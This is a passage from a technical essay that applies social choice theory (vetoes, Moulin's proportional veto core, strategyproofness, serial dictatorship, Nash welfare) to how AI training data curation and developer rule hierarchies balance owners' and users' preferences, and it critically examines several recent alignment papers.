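If we keep taking the overlap of decisive groups, we reach a smallest one, the oligarchy. Suppose one of its members prefers x to y but the target ranks y above x. Then the people who prefer y have prevailed against everybody else, so they are decisive, and so is their overlap with the oligarchy. But that overlap lacks the member who prefers x, so it is smaller than the smallest decisive group, which is impossible.

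An anonymous rule cannot give a veto to some people and not to others, so everyone must be in the oligarchy. If we also require the rule to rank x above y whenever somebody prefers x and nobody prefers y, only Sen's *Pareto-extension rule* remains, which treats every other pair as tied.

*Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals* (2026) describes Sen's rule as suggesting a way around Arrow's theorem, but the rule loses nearly all its usefulness in the process. For the five stakeholders, A, B and C all tie. If we add D, which everyone likes a little less than C, the rule ranks C above D, but A, B and C stay tied. When people rank options independently and at random, five people all agree about a given pair one time in 16, ten people one time in 512 and twenty people about one time in 524,000.

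The rule therefore does not select C. Its vetoes apply to comparisons between options, so a person can stop the group from ranking A above C but cannot remove A from consideration.

Gibbard traced the veto problem to two requirements that Arrow combined, and did not conclude that groups must accept vetoes. One is independence, which he read as a ban on using preferences about unavailable options. The other, which he called *fixity*, requires one group ranking to determine the choice from every set of available options. He argued that Arrow's reasons for independence undermine the case for fixity. A Borda count taken over the available options alone satisfies independence but violates fixity, which is why removing D changed the winner from C to A.

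### How fast agreement shrinks

A simpler way to reach C is to ask people which options they accept and keep the ones everyone accepts. This becomes harder as the group grows. If each of n stakeholders independently accepts a share a of the options, the expected share that all of them accept is aⁿ. The table shows the results when each accepts 80%.

| Stakeholders | Share of options that all accept | Chance that ten options include one that all accept |
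|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 98% |
| 10 | 11% | 68% |
| 20 | 1% | 11% |

Independence is a strong assumption, because people tend to reject the same bad options. If everyone rejected the same 20%, the overlap would stay at 80% for a group of any size. At the opposite extreme, five people could each reject a different fifth of the options and leave none that all five accept.

Requiring slightly less than unanimity makes a large difference. If every stakeholder accepts 80% of the options, the average option has the support of 80% of stakeholders, so at least one option must have at least that much support. With twenty stakeholders, there is always an option that at most four of them reject, however their opinions are related.

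The option with the most support may still be one that a large group rejects. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, consider people who differ in how many options they accept. Suppose half of the population accepts only one option, while each person in the other half accepts 80% of the remaining options, with their support spread evenly. The first half's option has 50% support and every other option has about 40%, so the inflexible half gets its choice and everyone in the flexible half rejects the result.

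The three researchers construct a rule that prevents this by giving extra weight to people who accept more options. For any share s, if more than 1 − s of the population each accept at least a share s of the options, at least one of them accepts the winner. For example, if more than 20% of the population each accept at least 80% of the options, at least one of them accepts the winner. Choosing the option with the most support guarantees this only if the group is larger than about 56% of the population. The rule does not guarantee that everyone will accept the winner, which may be impossible.

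### When nothing is acceptable to everyone

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that no single language model can satisfy the moral constraints of all cultural groups. In their framework, each group judges every action in every context as acceptable or unacceptable. A model is *universally aligned* if it takes only actions that all the groups accept. They make three assumptions:

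1. Each group has a consistent set of judgments.
2. In some context, one group accepts an action that another group rejects.
3. The model may not avoid the problem by refusing to act. In the formal version, somebody must accept every action it takes.

Their conclusion that universal alignment is impossible does not follow, because two groups can disagree about one action and still both accept another. Suppose one group accepts dinner suggestions with or without pork and another accepts only those without. The groups disagree about pork dishes, as the second assumption requires, but a model that always suggests a vegetable dish satisfies both.

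The argument works if the second assumption is that in some context no action is acceptable to every group. Habib and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they describe the groups' frameworks as "irreconcilably disjoint". But then the conclusion restates the assumption, and how often such contexts occur becomes an empirical question. They are most likely when the choice is binary. If one group thinks a model must report a user's confession and another thinks it must not, no option satisfies both. When the output is a piece of text, a summary of both positions may satisfy everyone. A refusal may too, and the formal version of the third assumption permits refusal if at least one group accepts it.

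Later in the same paper, Habib and colleagues make the conflict explicit by assuming that each of N groups accepts exactly one action, different for each group. If a policy chooses evenly among the N actions, every group will find some of its choices unacceptable. Habib and colleagues attribute this even split to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem concerns strategic voting and doesn't imply an even split. Any mixture of the N actions has the same total acceptance, including one that always favours a single group, so the even split comes from wanting to treat the groups equally.

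They then relax the constraints. Each group now gives its favourite action a score of 1 and every other action a low score ε, and it accepts a policy whose average score is at least τ. The even split gives each group

1/N + (1 − 1/N) · ε

which is below τ when N > (1 − ε)/(τ − ε). If ε is 0.1 and τ is 0.4, the limit is three groups. With three, each gets exactly 0.4 and accepts the lottery, and with four each gets 0.325 and rejects it.

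This version allows a single policy to satisfy several conflicting groups if there are not too many of them. It also assumes that no compromise exists, because every action is either somebody's favourite or scores only ε with everyone. An action like C, which all groups score at 0.4, would satisfy any number of them. The impossibility therefore holds for groups that have no preferences in common and need high scores to be satisfied, and a developer would have to find out whether real groups meet those conditions.

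### Moulin's proportional veto

Unanimity gives each person the power to block everything, and majority voting gives a minority no power to block anything. The French economist Hervé Moulin proposed a middle course in 1981, in which a group's power to block grows with its size. With m options and n people, a group of k can veto

⌈m · k/n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With ten options and five people this gives:

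| Size of group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options it can block | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

A group's members have to agree on what to block. Two people block an option if they both prefer the same seven or more options to it. The options that no group blocks form the *proportional veto core*.

Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option, even if every group uses its vetoes. The proof is easiest when there is one more option than there are people, so that a group of k people can veto exactly k options. Let the people take turns striking out the remaining option they like least, until one option, c, is left. Suppose some group of k could block c. Then its members would all prefer every option in some set B to c, and only k options would be outside B. But each member struck out an option they liked less than c, so the k options they struck out are all outside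 B. So is c, which makes at least k + 1 options outside B, a contradiction.

Among the five stakeholders choosing from options A, B and C, one person cannot veto any option, and a group of two or three can veto one. The group of two blocks A because they prefer both B and C to it. The group of three blocks B because they prefer both A and C to it. Neither group can block C, so C is the only option in the core. The rule selects this compromise using only rankings, whereas majority voting picks A and the Pareto-extension rule produces a tie.

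In *Computing the proportional veto core*, Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) discuss a similar profile, in which 60 people rank a over b over c and 40 rank b over c over a. Only b is in the core, but they think the right choice depends on what the group is deciding. If the options are meeting times, most people can probably attend b, whereas a would leave the hall half empty. If the options are settlements of an armed dispute, a is unlikely to stop the violence. But if they are candidates for president, 60% of the public would constantly challenge b.

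Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, apply the idea to the infinitely many possible written statements. They replace the count of options with a probability distribution over statements, such as the outputs of a language model. A group that makes up 30% of the population can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the distribution to it. They find a statement that approximately passes this test by drawing a sample of statements and repeatedly asking a randomly chosen person to remove their least favourite, until one remains. The sample size needed depends on the precision required, not the population's size.

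The distribution determines how much power each group has. Suppose a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a small minority 1% of the time. A minority of 2% can block the insult, since it prefers the other 99% of statements. If the model produced insults 60% of the time, even a minority of 40% could not block them all. Chooi and colleagues accept that people must find the distribution broadly acceptable, which moves part of the disagreement to the earlier choice of distribution.

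The same problem arises with a short list. If the ten options are B, C and eight versions of A, the three stakeholders who favour A can block five options, including both B and C. The other two can block only three versions of A, so the core contains only versions of A.

One response is to weight options by their support. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a family of rules in which an option's weight is its share of the places in people's top k. A group can block an option if the group's share of the population plus the total weight of the options it prefers is greater than 1. When k equals the number of options, all the weights are equal and the result is Moulin's core, which for A, B and C is C. When k is 1, A has a weight of 0.6, B has 0.4 and C has none. The three can now block C, because 0.6 + 0.6 is greater than 1, and the two can no longer block A, so the group gets the majority's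 favourite instead of the compromise.

Proportional vetoes also leave decisions unfinished. Ianovski and Kondratev show that with many voters, few options and random rankings, the core contains about half of the options on average, so the group needs another rule to choose among them. If people veto in turn, the order can change the winner, so treating them equally requires a random order or simultaneous vetoes.

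### For and against unanimity

The strongest reason to require unanimity is that it protects people a majority would otherwise ignore. A proportional veto does this only for groups that are large enough. If four of the five stakeholders favoured A and one favoured B, the four could block both B and C, leaving the fifth with an option worth 0 to them, which they could refuse under unanimity.

Unanimity also gives a decision a kind of legitimacy that a majority vote lacks, since nobody has to live with a result they rejected. This matters most when people cannot leave the group, or when outvoted members can wreck the result.

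However, unanimity protects whoever prefers the status quo, which may not be a vulnerable minority. Once A is in place, the three stakeholders who favour it can keep it there indefinitely, and a single person can do the same in a group of a thousand. People can also exaggerate what they find unacceptable. One of the three could claim to reject C in the hope of getting A, and nobody could prove that the claim was false.

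Requiring everyone's consent except one person's can bring back cycles. Suppose five people rank five options, each starting with a different option and following the same circular order. The first person ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the second ranks them 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and so on. Four of the five people then prefer 1 to 2, four prefer 2 to 3, and so on round to 5, which four prefer to 1. Sakamoto (2025), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, proves that cycles can occur even if the group follows the other members only when the remaining person doesn't have the opposite preference, for example because they can't compare the two options. To rule out such cycles, the group must sometimes let a person with no opposing preference block what everyone else wants.

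A test of whether anybody objects also ignores how much anybody benefits, so a bland answer that commits to nothing may pass when a useful one fails. The group can reduce this problem by also requiring Pareto efficiency, but among the single options that would remove only D, and C would remain.

These drawbacks depend on what happens when people fail to agree. Requiring everyone's consent is reasonable for an irreversible action if waiting does little harm. It works badly if the five stakeholders are choosing a site for a hospital and have no hospital until they agree, because whoever can manage longest without one has the most power over where it goes.

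## Two curators who conflict: owner-led refinement

The Owner and the Public may have no favourite in common. A company might most want cautious answers from its model, while its users most want frank ones. Neither side has a veto in the curation loop, so retraining continues whether or not they agree.

According to Theorem 4 of *The Alignment Game*, the Owner decides which outputs can survive and the Public chooses among them. Let A_O be the set of outputs that the Owner likes best, and let S be the outputs in A_O that the Public likes best. Falahati and colleagues state that for any distance η above zero there are positive constants such that, after t cycles,

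share of outputs further than η from A_O ≤ C₁ · exp(−c₁t)

share of outputs in A_O but further than η from S ≤ C₂ · exp(−c₂t)

In the limit, the model produces only outputs in S, in their original proportions. Suppose that a model can give four answers to a question:

| Answer | Owner's reward | Public's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| x | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| y | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| z | 0 | 5 | 5 |

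The Owner likes w and x best, and the Public prefers x to w, so Theorem 4 predicts that the model will end up producing only x. The Public's favourite, z, disappears. So does y, although the Owner values y only 1 less than x and the Public values it 3 more. Falahati and colleagues attribute this to the Owner's "first-mover advantage" and compare it to choosing from what a platform's algorithms have already filtered.

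### Serial dictatorship

Economists call this kind of rule a *serial dictatorship*. The first person in a fixed order keeps the options they like best, the next person keeps their favorites among those, and so on. Later people have a say only if everyone before them was indifferent between several options.

The same rule also gives the results for curators who agree, fully or partly. If the two share any favourites, the Public's best options within A_O are exactly the shared ones. The Owner's priority then makes no difference, because the shared favourites remain whoever chooses first.

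A serial dictatorship is Pareto efficient. Anything the Public likes better than x lies outside A_O, so switching to it would make the Owner worse off. But the rule isn't anonymous, because if the Public chose first, z would win. A slight change in preferences can also change the outcome abruptly. If the Owner's reward for x fell from 4 to 3.99, w would become the Owner's only favourite and the Public's reward would drop from 1 to 0.

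The Public's influence therefore depends on how many outputs tie for the Owner's first place. An Owner with a single favourite is a dictator, while one who only applies a pass-or-fail test may leave the Public thousands of outputs to choose from.

### Honest reporting and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Theorem 6 of *The Alignment Game* states that neither curator can gain by curating according to false rewards, whatever the other does. This is easy to check for a serial dictatorship. An honest Owner already gets one of its favourites. The Public can affect only the choice within the set the Owner has fixed, and picking honestly gets it the best output in that set.

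Few rules are strategyproof. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a theorem about rules that take a ranking without ties from each person and always return a single option. If at least three options can win and the rule is strategyproof, one person is a dictator whose first choice always wins. *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (2011) counts this theorem among the most famous in social choice theory.

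The proof is short for two people, whom we can call the Owner and the Public. It has four steps:

1. If x wins and someone changes their ranking without moving any option from below x to above it, x still wins. Suppose y won instead. If that person originally preferred y to x, they would have gained by submitting the new ranking. If they preferred x to y, they still do, so they would gain by going back to the old one.
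2. If both people prefer x to y, y cannot win. Suppose it did. Let both move x to first place and y to second. By step 1, y still wins. But x wins on some profile, and if both people move x to first place there and then rearrange the options below it, step 1 implies that x still wins. These are now the same ballots, so x and y would both have to win.
3. Suppose that the Owner ranks x first and y second, while the Public ranks y first and x second. By step 2, one of these two must win. Say it is x. Now let the Public move x to last place. Step 2 still rules out everything except x and y, and if y won, the Public would have gained by submitting this ranking in the first place. So x wins even when the Public ranks it last, and by step 1 it wins whenever the Owner ranks it first.
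4. Repeat step 3 with two other options, w as the Owner's favourite and v as the Public's. If v won, it would have to win whenever the Public ranked it first. But the Owner could then rank x first while the Public ranked v first, and both would have to win. So w wins, and the Owner gets w whenever it ranks w first. The same argument covers every other option.

If y wins in step 3, the Public is the dictator instead. Step 4 needs a third option because, with only two, the rule "choose x unless both people prefer y" is strategyproof and has no dictator. The theorem also holds for larger groups.

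Curators in the loop express rewards, which contain more information than rankings, but the theorem still applies. If two reward functions ranked the outputs identically but produced different winners, someone with one of those functions would gain by reporting the other. A strategyproof rule that picks a single winner therefore has to ignore the size of the rewards and use only the rankings.

Theorem 6 can therefore hold only if one curator has the kind of priority that Theorem 4 gives the Owner. If both curators could influence which of three or more outputs wins, one of them would sometimes gain by misreporting. The theorem does not cover rules that return a lottery, such as picking a person at random and following their ranking, which is both strategyproof and anonymous.

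### Honest reporting of a whole ranking

A rule could instead return a ranking of all the outputs, which leaves more room for compromise than a single winner. To know whether people would report honestly, we have to assume something about which group rankings they prefer. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) assumes that they want the result to be as close as possible to their own ranking, as measured by the *Kemeny distance*, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders.

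The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance from everyone's rankings. With suitable tie-breaking, it is strategyproof for up to three options, but not for four. In Lederer's example, five people rank four options, and one of them ranks them b, c, d, a. If everyone votes honestly, the group ranking is d, a, b, c, which disagrees with that person's ranking on four pairs. If that person swaps b and c on the ballot, the group ranking becomes c, d, a, b, which disagrees with their true ranking on three pairs.

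Lederer proves that the problem extends beyond this rule. With five or more options and an even number of people, no strategyproof rule is anonymous and respects every unanimous preference between two options. Two curators and five outputs are therefore enough for the impossibility. It also holds for four options if the number of people is a multiple of four. Lederer produced the proof with a computer search and verified it with a proof-checking program. Even the smallest version he found involves about 200 profiles.

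The result does not extend to every group. With four options, the computer search found rules that meet all the conditions for groups of three and five people. *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff* (Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers, 2025) had already presented one for two people. However, that rule is biased against one of the four options, ranking it last in 300 of the 576 possible profiles and each of the others last in 92.

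Some bias of this sort is unavoidable with two people. If the Owner wants x and the Public wants y, a rule that returns a single ranking must put either x or y first, and so favours either a person or an option. Athanasoglou and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for every even number of people.

They also show that if the rule must treat all options alike but need not be anonymous, the only strategyproof rules for two people that respect unanimity are *semi-dictator rules*. One person's ranking becomes the group's ranking, except that the other person decides the order of certain neighbouring pairs, at positions fixed in advance. With five options, for example, the Public might decide the order of the Owner's top two and of the Owner's bottom two.

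At least one position must separate the pairs that the Public decides, or the Owner could gain by misreporting its ranking. Suppose the Public decided the order of the options in positions 1 and 2, and of those in positions 3 and 4, and wanted to reverse the Owner's order in both pairs. The Owner could swap its second and third choices on the ballot, which would change both pairs. If the Public agreed with the order of the new pairs, it would leave them alone, and the result would differ from the Owner's true ranking on one pair instead of two. With 14 options, the required gaps let the Public decide at most five of the 91 pairs.

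A semi-dictator rule resembles owner-led refinement, but it can give the second person, the Public, slightly more power. The Public can reverse some of the Owner's strict preferences, which it cannot do in a serial dictatorship.

However, the Kemeny distance may not capture what the curators want. For a curator who ranks a over b over c, the rankings b, a, c and a, c, b are equally close to their own, but only the second puts their favourite first. If a model mostly produces whatever is ranked highest, it will mostly produce b under the first ranking and a under the second.

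Lederer also asks how much people could gain by misreporting, since a rule may be acceptable if the gains are small. He counts the pairs of options on which the result agrees with a person's true ranking, and divides the count when they misreport by the count when they are honest. With ten options, the Kemeny rule's worst-case ratio is between 35 and 45. The ratio has no upper limit for the Borda count and similar scoring rules, because the result may agree with an honest person on no pairs. The Minimal Compromise rule has the lowest ratio he finds, 8, so it is the least open to manipulation in this comparison. It is also the closest to a lowest common denominator, because it orders options by the worst position that anybody gives them.

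### Testing Theorem 4

Whether the curation loop is a serial dictatorship depends on how the Public's picks affect the next model. The paper's equations, read literally, leave those picks out. The picks are added to the dataset that the Owner's pools come from, but the equations assume that this dataset has about the same distribution as the model.

If only the Owner's picks train the next model, the Public has no effect. The Owner is indifferent between w and x, so the loop never changes the ratio between them. A model that starts with 25% of each answer ends with 50% w and 50% x. The first half of Theorem 4 holds, but the second half, which predicts 100% x, does not.

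Now suppose that the Public's picks feed back fully, so that both curators' picks shape the next model in every cycle. For very large pools, Falahati and colleagues show in their later paper that a pick multiplies each output's share by exp(r) and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. After both picks,

new share is proportional to old share · exp(r_O) · exp(r_P) = old share · exp(r_O + r_P)

where r_O and r_P are the Owner's and the Public's rewards. The output with the highest sum wins. In the example that is y, which rises from 25% to 76% after one cycle and 96% after two, although it is nobody's favourite. The Owner has no priority, because multiplying in the other order gives the same result.

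The earlier results for agreeing curators still hold after this change, since a shared favourite always has the highest sum, but Theorem 4 does not. Harsanyi's sum of utilities with equal weights replaces it, using the consistency of each curator's choices as the common scale. A curator picks the better of two outputs 73% of the time if the reward gap between them is 1, and 98% of the time if it is 4. A decisive curator therefore has more influence than a hesitant one, even if the hesitant one has more at stake.

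This lets a curator gain by exaggerating its rewards. If the Owner curates as though its rewards were four times as large, x has a sum of 16 + 1 = 17 and y has 12 + 4 = 16, so x wins and the Owner's true reward rises from 3 to 4. The Public can respond by curating as though its own rewards were doubled, which brings x to 18 and y to 20, so y wins again. Theorem 6 therefore also fails with full feedback and large pools.

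The result in Theorem 4 requires the Public's influence to keep accumulating, so that it can eliminate w, but also to become negligible relative to the Owner's, so that y cannot win. Suppose the Public's picks feed back only in cycles 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After t cycles, the Owner's rewards have counted t times and the Public's about √t times, so the score is 4t + √t for x and 3t + 4√t for y. These scores are equal at cycle 9. By cycle 25, x makes up 99% of outputs and the Public's influence has nearly eliminated w.

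Nothing in the loop's four steps creates such a schedule. Each new batch matters less as the dataset grows, but the Public picks from outputs that the Owner has already filtered, so the growth slows both curators' influence equally.

A simpler way to fix the theorem is to replace the Owner's Bradley–Terry choice with a strict filter. If the Owner releases only outputs in A_O, the Public never sees y or z, and its picks gradually replace w with x. A Bradley–Terry curator cannot filter strictly because it gives every output some chance of winning. With the filter, the Owner's priority would come from an absolute rule, since going first would not be enough.

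### A small advantage from going first

In his thesis, Falahati concludes that the order in which stakeholders curate is critical. The order has no effect with full feedback and very large pools, but it can decide the winner with small pools.

In this example, the Owner prefers one of two outputs and the Public prefers the other, with equal and opposite reward gaps of ln 4. Each curator therefore picks its favourite 80% of the time from a pair that contains both. The following figures, calculated from the loop's formulas with pools of two and full feedback, show the share of the Owner's favourite.

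| After cycle | Starting at 50% | Starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.4% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 52.9% | 38.9% |
| 10 | 77% | 29% |
| 20 | 99% | 4% |

In a pool of two, a curator has more power when its favourite is already common, because a rare favourite is missing from most pools. The Owner's favourite starts at 50%, and the Owner's pick raises it to 65%. The Public's favourite is then at only 35%, so the Public cannot quite reverse the change.

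The Owner's favourite eventually takes over if its starting share is above a turning point of just under 43%, and the Public's takes over if it is below. If the Public picked first, the turning point would be just over 57%. The order of picking therefore changes the winner only if the Owner's favourite starts between about 43% and 57%. Outside that range, the more common output wins in either order.

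The advantage is also fragile. If the Public picked its favourite from mixed pairs slightly more than 83% of the time instead of 80%, it would win from an even start despite going second. The advantage also vanishes as pools grow. In the limit, two equal and opposite curators cancel exactly, so the original mix lasts forever, but any difference in strength eventually removes one of the outputs.

### The two experiments

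Falahati and colleagues ran both of their experiments, one with points on a plane and one with short texts, for all three degrees of agreement. In the experiment with points, each curator had a circle of radius 1. Points inside it got a reward of 1, and points outside got −2 times their distance from the edge. The two circles coincided, overlapped with centres 1.5 apart, or did not overlap, with centres 3 apart.

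The dataset began with 1,000 points spread evenly over a square. In each of 100 rounds, the Owner chose 100 points, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to them and used it to generate 200 new points, and the Public chose 50 of those to add to the dataset. When the circles coincided, the points gathered inside them and both curators were almost fully satisfied. When the circles overlapped, the points gathered in the overlap. When the circles were apart, the points gathered in the part of the Owner's circle that the Public preferred.

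The last result matches Theorem 4, but it hardly distinguishes the theorem from the alternative in which the highest sum wins. Suppose the Owner's circle is on the left and the Public's is on the right. Theorem 4 predicts that the points will gather at the right-hand edge of the Owner's circle, where the reward is 1 for the Owner and −2 for the Public. At the left-hand edge of the Public's circle, the rewards are reversed. The sum is −1 in both places and lower everywhere else, so the Owner's edge also ties for the highest sum.

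The settings may even have favoured the Owner. Falahati and colleagues report a "temperature" of 0.5 for the Owner's choices, which ordinarily doubles the effect of its rewards, but give none for the Public's. If the Public's temperature was 1, the weighted sum would be highest only at the Owner's edge. A more informative test would make the Public's penalty steep enough to move the highest sum to the Public's edge while leaving Theorem 4's prediction unchanged.

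The rewards also drop suddenly from 1 to 0 at each circle's edge, although the theory assumes they are continuous. Without the drop, every point on the straight line between the two facing edges would have the same sum of rewards, including the midpoint, which is in neither circle. The theory also assumes that the original points become a negligible share of the dataset, but unless the researchers discarded old data, those points still made up a sixth of it at the end.

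The second experiment used GPT-2 and 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. In each round, the Owner selected 1,000 sentences, the researchers trained the model on them and generated 2,000 responses, and the Public selected 1,000 of those. Each curator preferred sentences within a certain range of word counts, but the paper's text and the caption of its results figure give different ranges.

| Case | Ranges in the text (Owner; Public) | Ranges in the caption (Owner; Public) | Reported average length |
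|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | 4; 4 | 4; 4 | 4 words, within 10 rounds |
| Partial agreement | 2–4; 4–6 | 1–3; 3–5 | about 3–4 words |
| Conflict | 1–3; 5–6 | 3–4; 5–6 | about 4 words |

The discrepancy matters most when the Owner and the Public conflict. If the caption is right, four words is the length in the Owner's range closest to what the Public wants, as Theorem 4 predicts. If the text is right, four words is outside both ranges and halfway between them, which looks like a compromise and contradicts the theorem. The discussion of the results also gives the Owner's range as 3–4 words, so the caption is probably correct.

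### When the Public can refuse

In Theorem 4, the Public has to choose from whatever the Owner leaves it. In practice, users can stop using a model, and citizens can vote against a proposal. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied such votes in 1978 by modeling an *agenda setter*, the only person who can make a proposal, which others must accept or reject.

Suppose a school board wants the largest budget it can get. The median voter would like to spend 100 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If voters reject the proposal, the budget stays at 60. This voter prefers any budget between 60 and 140 to the fallback, so the board can propose almost 140 and win. If the fallback were 20, the board could get almost 180. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the more power the board has.

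By the same reasoning, an Owner has less power if its users can leave. In the example with four answers, the Owner can insist on x if leaving is worth less than 1 to the Public. If a rival model would give the Public a reward of 2, the Public would reject both w and x, and the Owner would do best to offer y. The Public therefore loses less from the Owner's priority if there are good alternatives, although separate users may find it hard to threaten to leave together.

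### Who sets the limits in deployed models

Leading developers publish rules with a similar order of authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, sets out a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on the model, then users' instructions. Many of the model's other behaviors are defaults that a business or user can change.

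Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has much the same structure. Anthropic sets the outer limits, businesses adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users adjust it further within what the businesses allow. For example, a company with a homework app could restrict Claude to schoolwork, and a pupil could ask it for blunter feedback, but neither could get help building a biological weapon. The constitution also gives users some protections that businesses can't remove. For instance, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

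These documents describe how a model should treat instructions, so they are not examples of the curation loop. They resemble a serial dictatorship in which the first person applies a pass-or-fail test and is content with anything that passes. They also leave users more freedom than Theorem 4 does, because only the limits have to be the same for everyone, and users can choose differently within them. If A and B are both permitted, the two stakeholders who like B can have it in their own conversations while the other three have A.

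The best argument for putting the developer first is that some requests endanger people outside the conversation. If users could override every limit, anyone determined to cause harm could remove the ones that protect those people. A fixed order also makes clear who is responsible for the limits, which would be harder to tell if they emerged from millions of users' clicks.

Under a fixed order, or serial dictatorship, people have no reason to misstate their preferences, but they may still lie about themselves. A model's limits often depend on facts about the user, so someone who wants to know the lethal dose of a drug may falsely claim to be a nurse.

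The main objection to priority is that the outcome doesn't depend on how much each party stands to gain or lose. In the example, the Owner's gain of 1 outweighs the Public's loss of 3. Similarly, to avoid slight embarrassment or legal risk, a developer may forbid something that many users badly need. Falahati and colleagues also warn that once early choices become norms, users' feedback becomes "more about adaptation than agency".

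This objection is weaker if the limits cover only serious harms, because everything else is then open to users, and stronger if they also cover political and moral questions on which users reasonably disagree. The Owner's priority on those questions does not follow from the loop's equations, so the developer must justify it on other grounds.

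## Several curators filtering side by side: when diversity survives

When the Owner and the Public filter in turn, outputs that only one of them favours tend to disappear. Theorem 5 of *The Alignment Game* presents this as part of a wider impossibility. If two curators have different sets of favourites, it states, no process can have all three of these properties:

- *Full coverage*: the Owner's exclusive favourites and the Public's exclusive favourites both keep some weight forever.
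- *Symmetric influence*: swapping the curators' reward functions does not change the long-run result.
- *Independence of the start*: all starting models that can produce every output lead to the same long-run result.

Falahati and colleagues extend the claim in their abstract to every "recursive BT-based curation mechanism" (BT is short for Bradley–Terry). But the same four researchers prove in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that both sides' favourites can survive if each curator filters a separate share of the training data.

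### How far Theorem 5 reaches

The loop in *The Alignment Game* cannot achieve full coverage, because under Theorems 3 and 4 at least one curator's exclusive favourites always disappear. Treating the curators unequally or letting the result depend on the starting point would not prevent this. Falahati and colleagues tell designers to decide which of the three properties to sacrifice, but under their own theorems this loop loses coverage whichever one designers choose.

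If both curators' picks feed back fully and pools are large, each cycle multiplies the ratio between any two outputs by a fixed number. One of the outputs eventually vanishes unless that number is 1, in which case the ratio stays where it started. The designer therefore can't both preserve coverage and make the result independent of the starting point, even if they don't care about symmetry.

This argument works because filtering in turn multiplies the two curators' effects. It does not apply to a process that averages them.

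### Theorem 7 and the order of filtering

Theorem 7 of *The Alignment Game*, also about fairness, states that no "asymmetric sequential preference aggregation mechanism" can satisfy influence parity, Pareto optimality and uniqueness all at once. Influence parity means that the result is the same whoever goes first. Uniqueness means that the result does not depend on the starting model or on how ties are broken.

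If "asymmetric" means that the order can change the result, parity fails by definition, and the other two conditions are unnecessary. The serial dictatorship in Theorem 4 is asymmetric in this sense.

Theorem 7 is false if "asymmetric" means only that one curator goes first. Suppose a developer records the Owner's rewards, then the Public's, adds them up, and chooses at random among the outputs with the highest total. With finitely many outputs, this procedure has a unique result, which is Pareto efficient and does not depend on the order. The theorem therefore needs "asymmetric" to mean that the result depends on the order, and it adds little to that assumption.

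### Giving each curator a share of the data

In the later paper, each pick uses one curator's reward function, r₁ with probability q or r₂ with probability 1 − q. Over many picks, curator 1 supplies a share q of the training data and curator 2 supplies the rest. Neither can filter the other's picks before training.

For very large pools, we already know that a pick multiplies an output's share by exp(r) divided by the average of exp(r) over the model's outputs. Combining the two sets of picks gives

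new p(x) = p(x) · [q · exp(r₁(x)) / Z₁ + (1 − q) · exp(r₂(x)) / Z₂]

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂). With more curators, the bracket contains one term for each, weighted by that curator's share of the data.

Suppose that a model has two outputs, a and b. For curator 1, exp(r) is 4 for a and 1 for b, and for curator 2 it is the reverse. If a starts at 10%, Z₁ is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 and Z₂ is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7. With equal weights, the bracket for a is

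0.5 × 4/1.3 + 0.5 × 1/3.7 = 1.67

so a rises to 17%. Repeating the calculation gives 25%, 32%, 38% and 42% in the following rounds, and 49% after ten. If a starts above 50%, it falls towards 50% in the same way.

The model keeps both outputs because a curator boosts its favourite more when that favourite is rare. As a becomes rarer, Z₁ falls, so curator 1's picks multiply a's share by a larger number. When the same two curators instead filter in turn, with full feedback and large pools, their effects on the ratio of a to b cancel exactly, so a stays at 10%.

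### Climbing Nash welfare

We can describe the long-run result of this process, for any number of outputs and curators, as the maximum of a single quantity. Let

N = q · ln Z₁ + (1 − q) · ln Z₂

This is the logarithm of a weighted *Nash welfare*, the product of the curators' utilities, where each curator's utility is its average of exp(r). The logarithm rises steeply when a curator's utility is close to zero, so maximising N avoids leaving any curator with almost no utility. The bracket in the update rule is the rate at which N grows as the model produces more of x, so outputs spread in proportion to their contribution to Nash welfare.

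To check that N never falls, write p for the old shares and p′ for the new ones. The update multiplies each Z by some number. For curator 1, that number is the average of p′(x)/p(x) over the outputs that curator 1 picks. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so ln Z₁ rises by at least the average of ln(p′(x)/p(x)) over curator 1's picks, and likewise for curator 2. The two curators' picks together make up the new model, so weighting the two inequalities by q and 1 − q and adding them gives

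new N − old N ≥ sum over x of p′(x) · ln(p′(x)/p(x))

The right side is the KL divergence between the new and old models, which is zero only when they are the same, so N rises every round until the model stops changing.

If there are finitely many outputs and the starting model can produce them all, the process also cannot settle on a mix that fails to maximise N. N has no lower peaks, because each term is the logarithm of an average. At the maximum, the bracket is 1 for every surviving output and at most 1 for the others. If the model were approaching a mix that did not maximise N, some vanishing output would have a bracket above 1, and its share would grow again.

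In the example, N is highest when a has a share of (5q − 1)/3, provided this is between 0 and 1:

| Curator 1's weight | Long-run share of a |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 80% or more | 100% |

The result exaggerates differences in weight, because each curator sometimes picks the other's favourite. With sharper preferences, the shares come closer to the weights.

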